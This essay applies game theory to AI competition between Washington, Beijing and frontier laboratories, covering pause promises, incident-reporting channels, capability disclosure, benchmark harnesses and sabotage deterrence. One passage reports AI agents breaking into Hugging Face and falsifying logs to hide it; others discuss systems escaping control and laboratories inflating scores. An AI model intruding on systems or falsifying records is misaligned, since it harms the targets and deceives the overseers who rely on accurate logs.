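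The stag hunt takes its name from two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each can catch rabbits alone. If the competition over AI has this structure, pausing together is the best outcome for both sides. A side that expects its rival to pause will want to pause too, so the promise is self-committing and talk might help.

In 1990 the economist Robert Aumann objected that it might not. Each side wants the other to pause whatever it plans to do itself, because a rival's pause raises its own payoff from 7 to 8 even if it races. A side that plans to race will therefore also promise to pause, and the promise does not reveal the plan. The listener is left with its earlier estimate p of the chance that the other side will pause. Pausing is worth 9p, and racing is worth 8p + 7(1 − p), or 7 + p. Pausing pays only if:

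9p ≥ 7 + p

p ≥ 7/8

If a listener thought there was a 60% chance that the speaker would do what it promised, the promise gives it no good reason to raise that estimate. A listener that already put the chance at 90% did not need the promise.

Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the argument's force but suspect that talk would still do a lot to help the hunters cooperate. They compare the situation to a company telling its only competitor, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." The company would like the competitor to agree even if it meant to cheat, so by Aumann's reasoning the offer conveys no information. Yet antitrust law discourages competitors from talking about prices, and Farrell and Rabin think experience supports the law. They add that such an offer becomes self-signalling if cheating leads to something worse than the original competition. By the same logic, if a broken pause would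 set off a more intense race than the present one, a laboratory that planned to cheat would not want the pause.

The required probability is as high as 7/8 mostly because pausing alone has a payoff of 0. If that payoff were 5, because the pauser could notice the breach early and resume, the required probability would fall to 2/3. Reducing the damage from misplaced trust therefore makes talk more useful, even if nobody becomes more honest.

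### Which game are the AI rivals playing?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race toward superintelligence or pause. Superintelligence here means an AI system far better than humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking. The paper assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. An uncontrolled system would harm both states, whichever of them built it.

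In a simplified version of the game, a safe win is worth 1, a mutual pause 0, and a catastrophe −C. Breaking the pause gives an 85% chance of winning and a 15% chance of catastrophe, so it is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, which is negative if C is above about 5.7. A government that considers losing control six times as bad as winning is good would therefore keep a pause if it expected its rival to keep it. If it expected its rival to race, it would race too, because pausing alone would give up the chance of winning without removing the danger. This government is in a stag hunt, whereas one that sets C at 3 would break the pause even if it expected its rival to keep it.

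In the full model, racing is the only stable outcome when the states are nearly level and catastrophe seems mild compared with losing. A smaller advantage for the winner or moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. In some cases, the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake, so only the leader's promise to pause would be sincere.

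Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, but they rely heavily on open letters and polls, including polls of Americans, which are weak evidence of how the Chinese leadership sees the danger. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. The structure of the model is more convincing than its forecast. In particular, the two governments may disagree about C, in which case one faces a stag hunt and the other a prisoner's dilemma.

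### How talk could stop an arms race

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, reach a more hopeful result than Aumann by letting the players differ. Two governments decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. Each receives one of these payoffs:

| | Rival builds | Rival refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −c | μ − c |
| Refrain | −d | 0 |

Here c is the government's cost of building, which its rival cannot see, μ is the benefit of being the only one to build, and d is the loss from being the only one not to. A government with a cost below μ will build no matter what its rival does. Even if such governments are very rare, a government with a slightly higher cost will build as a precaution against them. That alarms governments with still higher costs, and the fear can spread until every government builds, although nearly all of them would have preferred that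 nobody did.

Talk can reduce the chance of an arms race from one to nearly zero under the following conditions:

- Each government's cost is private and independent of the other's. Both costs come from the same smooth distribution, which runs from zero to a known maximum.
- Even the highest possible cost is below d, so every government would build if it were sure that its rival would.
- F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible c, where F(c) is the probability that a government's cost is c or less. This "multiplier condition" makes the race certain if nobody talks.
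- μ is close enough to zero that governments determined to build are sufficiently rare.

Before choosing whether to build, the governments simultaneously announce "dove" or "hawk". Although all of them want an unarmed rival, not all say "dove". Governments with fairly low costs care most about matching the rival, and they say "hawk" because it removes the uncertainty about what the rival will do. If both governments say "hawk", both refrain, and if only one does, both build. Governments with ordinary costs say "dove" and refrain if they hear "dove" in return. The most aggressive governments also say "dove" but then build.

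The announcements help because fairly tough governments do not say "dove". An ordinary government that hears "dove" therefore knows that its rival is either ordinary or extremely aggressive. If extreme aggression is rare enough, it is reasonable to trust the rival, and the fear stops spreading.

The rarity condition is strict. In an invented example, costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, d is 2 and μ is 0.0027, so only 0.27% of governments would build regardless. Without talk, all governments build. With talk, Baliga and Sjöström's equations imply that neither side builds in about 81% of pairings, and that an aggressive government builds against a trusting one in another 8%. If μ rises to 0.0117, so that 1.2% would build regardless, neither side builds in only about 66% of pairings.

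Baliga and Sjöström show that some exploitation is unavoidable. Any talk that sometimes prevents an arms race must let the most aggressive governments pass as peaceful, because they would never choose to reveal themselves. Their example is the 1935 naval accord, which limited Germany's fleet to 35% of Britain's and which Hitler never intended to respect. The theorem shows only that useful talk is possible, because the same game also has an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the announcements and builds weapons.

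Whether the hopeful result applies to AI depends mainly on μ, the benefit of being alone in front. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that American policymakers' logic was that "this is a winner-takes-all race". If they really believe this, μ is large, the game is closer to a prisoner's dilemma and the result does not apply. It fits better where a lead brings little benefit and falling behind is frightening. Those conditions plausibly hold for an agreement not to connect AI to nuclear weapons, but not for an agreement to stop frontier training, at least as Washington sees it.

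Talk might also help by directing inspectors. In a later model from Baliga and Sjostrom's *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), a small country's statements can trigger inspections when these are most valuable to a larger country. Tougher messages make an inspection more likely, and they must also come with a greater risk that the country is arming. For AI, this suggests that declarations about data centres could be useful even if nobody fully trusted them, provided inspectors could follow up.

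### Speaking to more than one audience

The discussion so far has assumed a single listener, but a public statement about AI reaches rivals, voters, regulators and investors at once. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that adding a second audience can make a speaker more honest or less honest.

Suppose a laboratory knows whether it would join a pause, and regulators and investors each want to find out. The table gives invented values for what the laboratory gains if an audience believes the truth instead of the opposite.

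| The truth | Regulators believe it | Investors believe it | Both believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would pause | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| It would race | −1 | +3 | +2 |

A laboratory that would race gains 1 by lying to regulators in private, so regulators cannot trust a private assurance. A laboratory that would pause gains 1 by lying to investors in private, so investors cannot trust one either. In public, the laboratory must tell both audiences the same thing, and it gains 2 in total by being honest, whether it would race or pause. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. In general, a public statement can be fully informative only if the speaker's total gain from honesty is at least zero in both rows.

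The total can also be negative. Suppose a diplomat would gain 1 by telling a foreign counterpart the truth, whether or not his government would accept inspections. If it would, admitting this publicly would also lose him 3 with nationalists at home, for a total of −2. He can be honest in private, but in public he would deny it either way, so his counterpart learns nothing from the denial. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion and give summits and treaty negotiations as examples. They warn that if all negotiating statements were public, little might remain except posturing.

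Private diplomacy lets negotiators explore concessions without an audience punishing them for it, but that audience also cannot punish them for breaking a private promise. It makes sense to find out in private what each side would accept and then announce the agreement publicly, so that the audience can punish whoever breaks it.

The comparison between public and private statements changes when a speaker can prove what it says, for example by showing the results of a safety test. *Lobbying with two audiences* finds that mutual discipline, in which the presence of both audiences makes a speaker believable, then disappears. Instead, a speaker may reveal everything to each audience in private but not when both are present. Exchanges of test results between the United States and China may therefore work better in private, even if a public statement of intent would be more believable than a private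 one.

### What Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that they would favour a pause if all the others paused. In the stag hunt, this means they prefer a payoff of 9 to one of 8. They may well have this preference, but Aumann's objection applies, since a laboratory that planned to race would also want everyone else to stop. The condition also protects the speaker, because nobody can find out whether the promise was sincere as long as one developer keeps going.

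The word "all" makes the promise even harder to act on. Suppose there are 11 frontier developers in the two countries, and a single racer reduces a pauser's payoff to 0. Each developer then needs a 7/8 chance that all ten others will pause. If their decisions are independent, each of the ten must be about 98.7% likely to pause. Friendly remarks could not produce that much confidence without some way of checking.

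In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a government that says "hawk" is announcing that it will match its rival, much as the two executives did. The announcement is believable because it leads every dove that hears it to build, which other kinds of government would avoid. The Davos statements provoked no such reaction, so they are less useful for telling sincere speakers from the rest.

The condition was more informative than the promise. Anthropic's head was in effect admitting that the company would not pause alone. Because Anthropic presents itself as cautious, he had less to gain from that admission than from sounding willing to stop. A month later the company withdrew its commitment to pause, giving much the same reason.

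Governments were also listening, and they could impose a pause on everyone. A laboratory that secretly wanted to race would take some risk by telling them it would accept a pause, because they might then impose one. The statements' value to a government as evidence therefore depends on how likely the speakers thought it was to act. Anthropic complained a month later that the political climate had turned against regulation, so the risk was probably small.

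### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023 in Woodside, California, where President Xi Jinping appeared serious about setting up an emergency channel. A large American delegation went to talks in Geneva in 2024 with high hopes, but four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed runaway AI as an academic worry and quickly turned to American export controls.

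Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the Chinese "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". This suspicion is reasonable in Crawford and Sobel's model. The United States was ahead and already restricting chip sales, so a limit on AI could have preserved its lead whether or not the danger was real. If Beijing estimated the American bias at 0.25 or more, it would learn nothing from even a sincere warning.

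American officials similarly distrust Chinese statements. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and was in Geneva, doubts that China is as uninterested in AGI as it claims. The newspaper also describes a familiar pattern in which Beijing says it is behind and obtains concessions. Neither claim is self-signalling, because China would deny interest in AGI even if it were secretly racing to build it, and would say it was behind even if it were nearly level.

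Beijing's guidance to its own companies is better evidence. It stresses applications, and most insiders think it reveals China's true intentions, according to the Los Angeles Times. The government has reason to be honest with this second audience. If it wanted to win the AGI race, telling companies to work on factory software just to fool Washington would divert their money and engineers from that race. A secret programme could still exist alongside the guidance, so the evidence is good but not conclusive.

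In November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must remain in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to believe because each government had strong reasons to keep it. But it revealed little about either side's intentions on other issues, since even an aggressive government wants to control its own warheads. Sullivan valued it mainly as proof that the two countries could agree on something about AI. He urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but it did not seem very interested.

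The administration changed its mind in 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview alarmed both governments. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, and TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed an agreement to start an intergovernmental dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. That was a promising subject for cheap talk because neither government wants criminals or terrorists to have such models, so each has less reason to mislead the other about them.

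Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested that keeping disputes such as chip exports for separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. It might, but it could also make the talks less informative. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, describes work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh showing that talk about several issues can convey information when talk about a single issue could convey none. A government can exaggerate how much it cares about any one issue, but it can't rank every issue first. If Beijing had to choose between more chips and stricter limits on cyberweapons, Washington would learn something from the choice that it couldn't learn from a general expression of concern.

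The two sides may also want different agreements. Washington might prefer safety rules that leave export controls alone, while Beijing might accept the rules only if the controls are relaxed. Farrell and Rabin compare such cases to a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. Each proposal is sincere, but conflicting proposals leave the two sides without an agreement, and bargaining can use up much of an agreement's value.

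Trump and Xi met again at the White House in September and agreed to set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents. The American government calls the wider talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA, the American state broadcaster, that one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

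Crawford and Sobel's model can be used to estimate where that threshold could hold. A country whose AI has caused an incident would like the other to react somewhat less strongly than the facts deserve. Suppose severity runs from 0 to 1, and the reporting country wants a reaction 0.1 below what the other would choose if it knew the facts. If the rule is to report everything above 0.5, the other country will react at 0.75 to a report and at 0.25 to silence. The reporting country will then prefer silence for incidents between 0.5 and 0.6. Once the other country realises this, it will react more strongly to both silence and reports, which gives the reporting country reason to stay silent about still more serious incidents. This continues until the threshold reaches 0.7, above which the reporting country prefers to report. A channel limited to grave incidents may therefore be more reliable than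 one that also covers lesser ones.

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said that their interests would "not always coincide" and that nobody should have illusions about their differences. He was speaking to Americans who distrust China as well as to Beijing. Those Americans would object to the promise of cooperation, which makes it slightly more informative to Beijing. The warning about differences would please them whether or not he meant it, so Beijing could learn less from it.

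Bessent expected the dialogue to advance when Trump and Xi met at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Experts who spoke to VOA beforehand did not expect a sweeping agreement. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, had said that the September results might already be near the limit of what the relationship allowed, because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. Sam Bresnick of CSET thought the realistic goal was to start discussing how each country sees the risks.

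Discussing incidents that both governments already know about could still help. In 2026, for example, almost 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide the break-in. If American officials' account of the episode matched what Beijing had learned from its own sources, Beijing would have some evidence that they were candid before it had to rely on a report it could not check.

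## How do rivals show, hide and exaggerate what their AI can do?

Claims about capability are often easier to check than accounts of an incident, because a developer can let others run its model. But evidence that convinces a rival may also help that rival.

A state that shows what its AI can do may deter an attack and gain leverage in negotiations, and a company that does so may attract investors and engineers. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that people side with likely winners. Hiding a capability makes it harder for rivals to copy, counter or attack it.

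Some capabilities lose most of their value once a rival learns about them. A new tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but a way of disabling missiles through a software flaw may not. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call the second kind of capability clandestine. In the 1960s the United States secretly tracked Soviet missile submarines. After a spy ring told the Soviets, the Americans needed years to recover some of that ability.

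Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that states in a long peacetime competition reveal secret military capabilities when they have another way to do the same job and the adversary may be unable to counter what is revealed. In 1983, for example, the Reagan administration revealed that it had listened to Soviet air-defence radio when Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner. It had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul. But it apparently kept quiet about a programme for jamming Soviet command systems, because the Soviets could have fixed the weakness fairly easily. The theory's main test is one long case study of submarine hunting, so it is better supported for the Cold War than for AI.

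A secret list of flaws in a rival's software loses value if it is revealed, because the rival can patch them. A developer loses less by showing that its model writes good code, although rivals can train their own models on its outputs.

A state can sometimes avoid the trade-off between revealing a capability and protecting it by showing what it does but hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked, while apparently feeding them false details of how. AI developers do something similar when they sell access to a model but keep its parameters and training methods secret. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, notes that a partial display can also lead rivals to waste money on countermeasures against a capability they only partly understand.

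### Why silence should look like weakness

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that withholding information can fail to conceal it. Suppose laboratories' capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each laboratory can prove its figure to investors for free, and investors assume that a silent laboratory is average, at 50. Every laboratory above 50 then publishes its proof. Those still silent average 25, so investors lower their estimate and the laboratories above 25 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the weakest laboratory has no reason to publish.

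The argument holds only if the proof is hard to fake, giving it has no downside for the laboratory, and the audience knows the laboratory has it. None of these conditions is safe to assume in AI.

Secrecy also protects a laboratory from being copied, which probably matters most to the strongest. Suppose laboratories that score above 80 out of 100 never publish, because being copied would hurt them more than being believed would help. Unravelling then stops at about 43, because the silent laboratories, those below 43 and those above 80, have an average score of 43, and a laboratory at that level gains nothing by publishing. Nearly a third of the silent laboratories are then above 80.

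Laboratories can also choose which tests to publish. If random error typically moves a score by 5 points (one standard deviation), a laboratory that runs ten equally hard tests and publishes only the best score will look about 7.7 points better than it is. Investors could subtract the 7.7 points if they knew about the other nine tests, but the laboratory doesn't have to mention them.

Finally, outsiders rarely know what a developer has in-house. American laboratories often keep their best models internal for months. If a laboratory publishes nothing about a stronger model, outsiders cannot tell whether it is hiding one or doesn't have one.

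### What each kind of evidence would cost to fake

Developers can easily make benchmark scores look more impressive than they are. OpenAI said its o3 model scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored below 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and apparently told its maker, Epoch AI, not to disclose this until o3 was announced. The funding gave outsiders a reason to doubt a score they had taken as independent, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI misused the problems. Inventing a score is much riskier when an outside tester holds private questions, because the developer would have to obtain the questions or corrupt the tester.

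A release is the hardest evidence to fake, especially if the developer publishes the model's parameters and anyone can run it. But it only establishes a minimum, because the developer may have a better model or may have removed abilities from the public version. A release is also better evidence of the model's abilities than of its developer's. In April 2026 a White House memo accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to the Los Angeles Times. A company that relied on distillation could release a strong model without being able to build one as good on its own.

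This evidence may also become scarcer. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a July 2026 Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

Research papers are hard to fake if others can try the method, but an honest paper also gives rivals that method. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists several reasons economists have suggested for why firms in patent races publish anyway. A firm may want to show its strength and commitment, scare off competitors that dislike risk, or put an idea on record so that nobody else can patent it. Because a laboratory can easily leave out the crucial step, its silence is weaker evidence of ignorance than a paper is of knowledge.

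Faking a large purchase of chips or electricity costs nearly as much as making one, but hiding what the purchase is for costs far less. ChinaTalk points out that satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show which chips are inside or how heavily they are used, and that nobody has a high-confidence estimate of China's computing power for AI. During a building boom, a secret project could sit inside an ordinary-looking data centre. Its staff might be harder to hide, because China has few star AI researchers and most of them know one another.

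Training-cost claims are the cheapest to fake. Outsiders do not see the accounts, and the developer decides what to count.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In a December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.576 million. A month later it released R1, a model built on V3 that reasons at length before answering, and many people took the V3 figure as the cost of catching up with the best American models. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether developers would need as many chips as expected.

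DeepSeek claimed only that training V3 took 2.788 million hours of chip time, which would cost about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It stated that this total left out earlier research and experiments. The total also left out the price of buying the chips and the extra training that turned V3 into R1.

Outsiders could partly check DeepSeek's figure. The published model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, or word fragment, and training takes about six calculations per parameter per token. DeepSeek said it used 14.8 trillion tokens, which makes roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. The chips could have done that in the stated time at about a third of their top speed in a standard number format. This makes the figure plausible for a single training run, although the token count is DeepSeek's own claim.

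Observers drew different lessons from DeepSeek's R1. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) treats it as evidence that better algorithms can matter as much as chips. The article also quotes The Cipher Brief, which reported that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, and which inferred that American intelligence had given no warning. A more suspicious observer could say that DeepSeek was hiding restricted chips it had obtained, or that distillation had spared it much of the cost of research.

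A low figure would have suited DeepSeek in each of these cases, because it made the company look brilliant and American export controls look useless. The figure was therefore weak evidence of how many chips DeepSeek had. People didn't have to trust DeepSeek's accounts to judge the model itself, which was strong evidence that a Chinese company had come close to the frontier.

### A model that few people could use

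On 7 April, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, in which partners including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation would use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic didn't release the model to the public (Willison, 2026). The company said it had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

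People have good reason to be suspicious when a company says its product is too dangerous to sell. OpenAI at first withheld its GPT-2 model in 2019 because of possible misuse, and some critics called this a publicity stunt (Fortune, 2025).

The claims about Mythos were easier to believe because the partners could check them. A company told of a flaw in its own browser, for example, can test whether the flaw exists. Several partners had invested in Anthropic, but even they would not want their engineers to waste time on bugs that didn't exist. Anthropic also offered $100 million in usage credits (Carvão, 2026, *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*). The credits are weaker evidence because they probably cost Anthropic less than $100 million, and a company that was exaggerating might have spent as much to get attention.

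Anthropic showed what Mythos could do while keeping the model out of rivals' hands. It could reveal the software flaws Mythos found because it wanted software makers to fix them. An intelligence service with the same model would want to keep the flaws secret, because every patch would close a way into somebody's network. So a government's silence is poor evidence that it has no such model. Four ChinaTalk contributors put the chance that China would keep its first Mythos-level model inside the state at between 10% and 45%.

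The display influenced governments, since alarm over Mythos helped revive the talks between Washington and Beijing. The Los Angeles Times pointed out that it also gave Beijing an argument that if only the Americans are racing toward systems that humans might lose control of, the Americans should be the ones to stop.

This kind of secrecy may not last long. By October, Anthropic was letting qualified security professionals apply to use a newer version of Mythos through a programme with three levels of access.

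### Two scores for one model

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation published two sets of scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The scores differed because of the harness, the software around a model that controls what it can see, remember and use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort.

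| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness gives all developers' models the same minimal interface, and a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The adapter affected scores more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort and no adapter.

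OpenAI had already complained about the official harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its researchers explained that the harness discarded a model's private reasoning after each move and eventually dropped the oldest moves too. Changing both settings raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The researchers argued that the new settings matched how customers use the model.

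That is a fair argument about what Astra can do, but the standard harness is better for comparing Astra with other models. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. The proper comparison was Astra's 62.7% on that harness against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a huge improvement.

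A rival that wanted to know who was ahead would learn little from the 99.9% score, because with a good enough harness both companies' models score near the top of the scale. The Next Web reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. The standard harness does show a clear gap, with the other company's model at 62.7% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%.

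In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) found that OpenAI also edited other numbers in its launch post after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, the share of answers in which it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and later back to 4.2%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use the term "benchmaxxing" for developers rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gave a more innocent explanation, that scores routinely shift in the hours before a launch. Some of the edits favoured Anthropic, so they aren't clear evidence of cheating. Chen suggested that companies say what they changed and why, which would make future numbers easier to trust.

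In its launch post, OpenAI quoted Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who called Astra "the best model we've ever tested". In its own post, the foundation called the result a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

### Does better information calm a race?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that rivals can become more afraid when they see each other clearly. In its model, each team has a capability drawn uniformly at random from 0 to μ and chooses a level of safety s from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e measures enmity between teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

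If all capabilities are public, the leader cares mainly about its lead Δ over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The leader is safe from a challenge as long as:

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

s ≤ Δ/e

With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. This is an algebraic version of Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows.

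The outcome is different if each team knows only its own capability. A capable team expects to win anyway and can afford to be careful, so a reckless winner is likely only when every team is weak. When capabilities are public, it is enough for the top two to be close. For two teams with full enmity and μ = 4, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
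| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% |
| Only their own | 8% |
| Everyone's | 23% |

Openness about capabilities can reduce the risk of disaster when enmity (e) is lower and cutting corners matters more relative to capability (a lower μ). With e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own. But the risk is lowest, at 50%, if no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

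Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If two states have performance levels k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability:

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, luck stops affecting who wins, and the model with public information gives the earlier result.

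When luck matters, a state gains little by cutting corners, even if it knows that its rival is close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is then safer than private information, because states that discover a wide gap compete less. In their main example, public information becomes more dangerous only when luck matters so little that a lead of 0.2 gives more than about a 77% chance of winning (m above about 6). They agree with Armstrong and colleagues that complete ignorance is never more dangerous than private information.

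A state that exaggerates what its AI can do may not get the benefits of a large visible lead. A rival that cannot check the boast may speed up instead of giving in, as the United States did after Khrushchev's claims about Soviet missiles.

In both models, a reckless laggard does no damage unless it wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster. Each side's caution then protects it less, so each chooses to be less cautious. With full enmity, equal influence on the overall risk and no knowledge of capabilities, both choose half as much safety as before, unless they had more than they needed. This seems closer to AI, where a laggard's system can escape or attack someone as easily as a leader's.

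Nobody has measured m for AI. DeepSeek's unexpected success suggests that luck and ideas still matter, but steady returns from more computing power would make the race more decisive. The effect of better information may also differ between pairs of rivals. It could calm Washington and Beijing if it confirmed a lead of six to nine months, but it could push two American laboratories that are weeks apart to do less testing. Both models also depend on the information being accurate and on nobody choosing what to reveal. The ARC-AGI-3 scores show that this is optimistic.

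Sarah Kreps argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure of each other's capabilities, so a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is itself the danger, because competitors already cut corners on safety. In the models, transparency seems to help stability mainly when it doesn't also speed up the race.

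### Deterrence by sabotage needs something to observe

Information about rivals' AI matters even more if states plan to attack on the basis of it. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If a state seemed about to dominate through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks and in the extreme with missiles. This threat is meant to deter every state from trying.

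AI Frontiers objects that states could not see enough to know when to attack. They can see chips and data centres, but not a breakthrough in algorithms. Progress could come faster than spies can report it, and the work is spread over many laboratories and sites. Spying could also cause a crisis, partly because an agent who can monitor a project can usually steal from it too.

False alarms could outnumber correct ones even if intelligence services judged most AI projects correctly. If 20 of 1,000 large projects were real bids for dominance, and intelligence services flagged 90% of these but also 5% of the harmless ones, they would raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones. A state that attacked after every alarm would hit a harmless project almost three times out of four.

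According to AI Frontiers, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to develop ways to distinguish destabilising AI projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs a consumer service. They consider espionage and sabotage relatively easy. They expect AI-assisted verification to help in the far future, when AI development might need less centralisation or computing power.

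The first part of this reply is somewhat persuasive. If a second, independent source were as accurate as the first and states acted only when both agreed, about 87% of the alarms would be correct. But states would miss 19% of the real bids instead of 10%, and they would need time to consult the second source. AI Frontiers argues that a fast breakthrough would not leave them that time. It also doubts that AI-assisted verification would help, since the tools do not exist and might arrive too late.

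Better monitoring would also be hard to negotiate. In the same collection as Kreps and Brundage, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to see both military and economic secrets. They would prefer leading states and companies to agree on standards, such as distinct hardware, that make military systems recognisable from outside.

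MAIM could also reduce the evidence of rivals' progress that it depends on. A laboratory that shows a breakthrough may win investors, but under MAIM it may also provoke an attack. According to AI Frontiers, China, for example, might spread false information to look less advanced than it is. The most advanced projects would then have the most reason to stay quiet, so a rival could no longer take silence as a sign of weakness.

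## What does a competitor do when it thinks it is losing?

Economists have studied losing competitors most closely in patent races, where companies spend money on research and the first to make a discovery gets the patent. They found that a laggard may quit long before the race ends, even when it still has a fair chance of winning. If laggards in AI behaved like this, an observer could take a rival's continued work as proof that it still had hope. But the result depends on assumptions that often fail in AI, and a competitor that thinks it is losing has many options besides quitting.

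### Why a small lead can end a race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) considers two companies trying to make the same discovery. Either could profit from the research if it worked alone, but both would lose money if neither quit. Each company's chance of making the discovery grows with its experience, and the company that started first always has more. It is therefore the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable whatever its rival does, and the rival would then have to quit. The rival can foresee this, so it quits at once to save its money, even if it started only a day later.

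The laggard quits even when its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. It will compete only if it might overtake the leader and become the favourite, a change Fudenberg and colleagues call leapfrogging. This can happen if the research has several stages and the laggard gets lucky in one, or if the leader learns about the laggard's work only after a delay.

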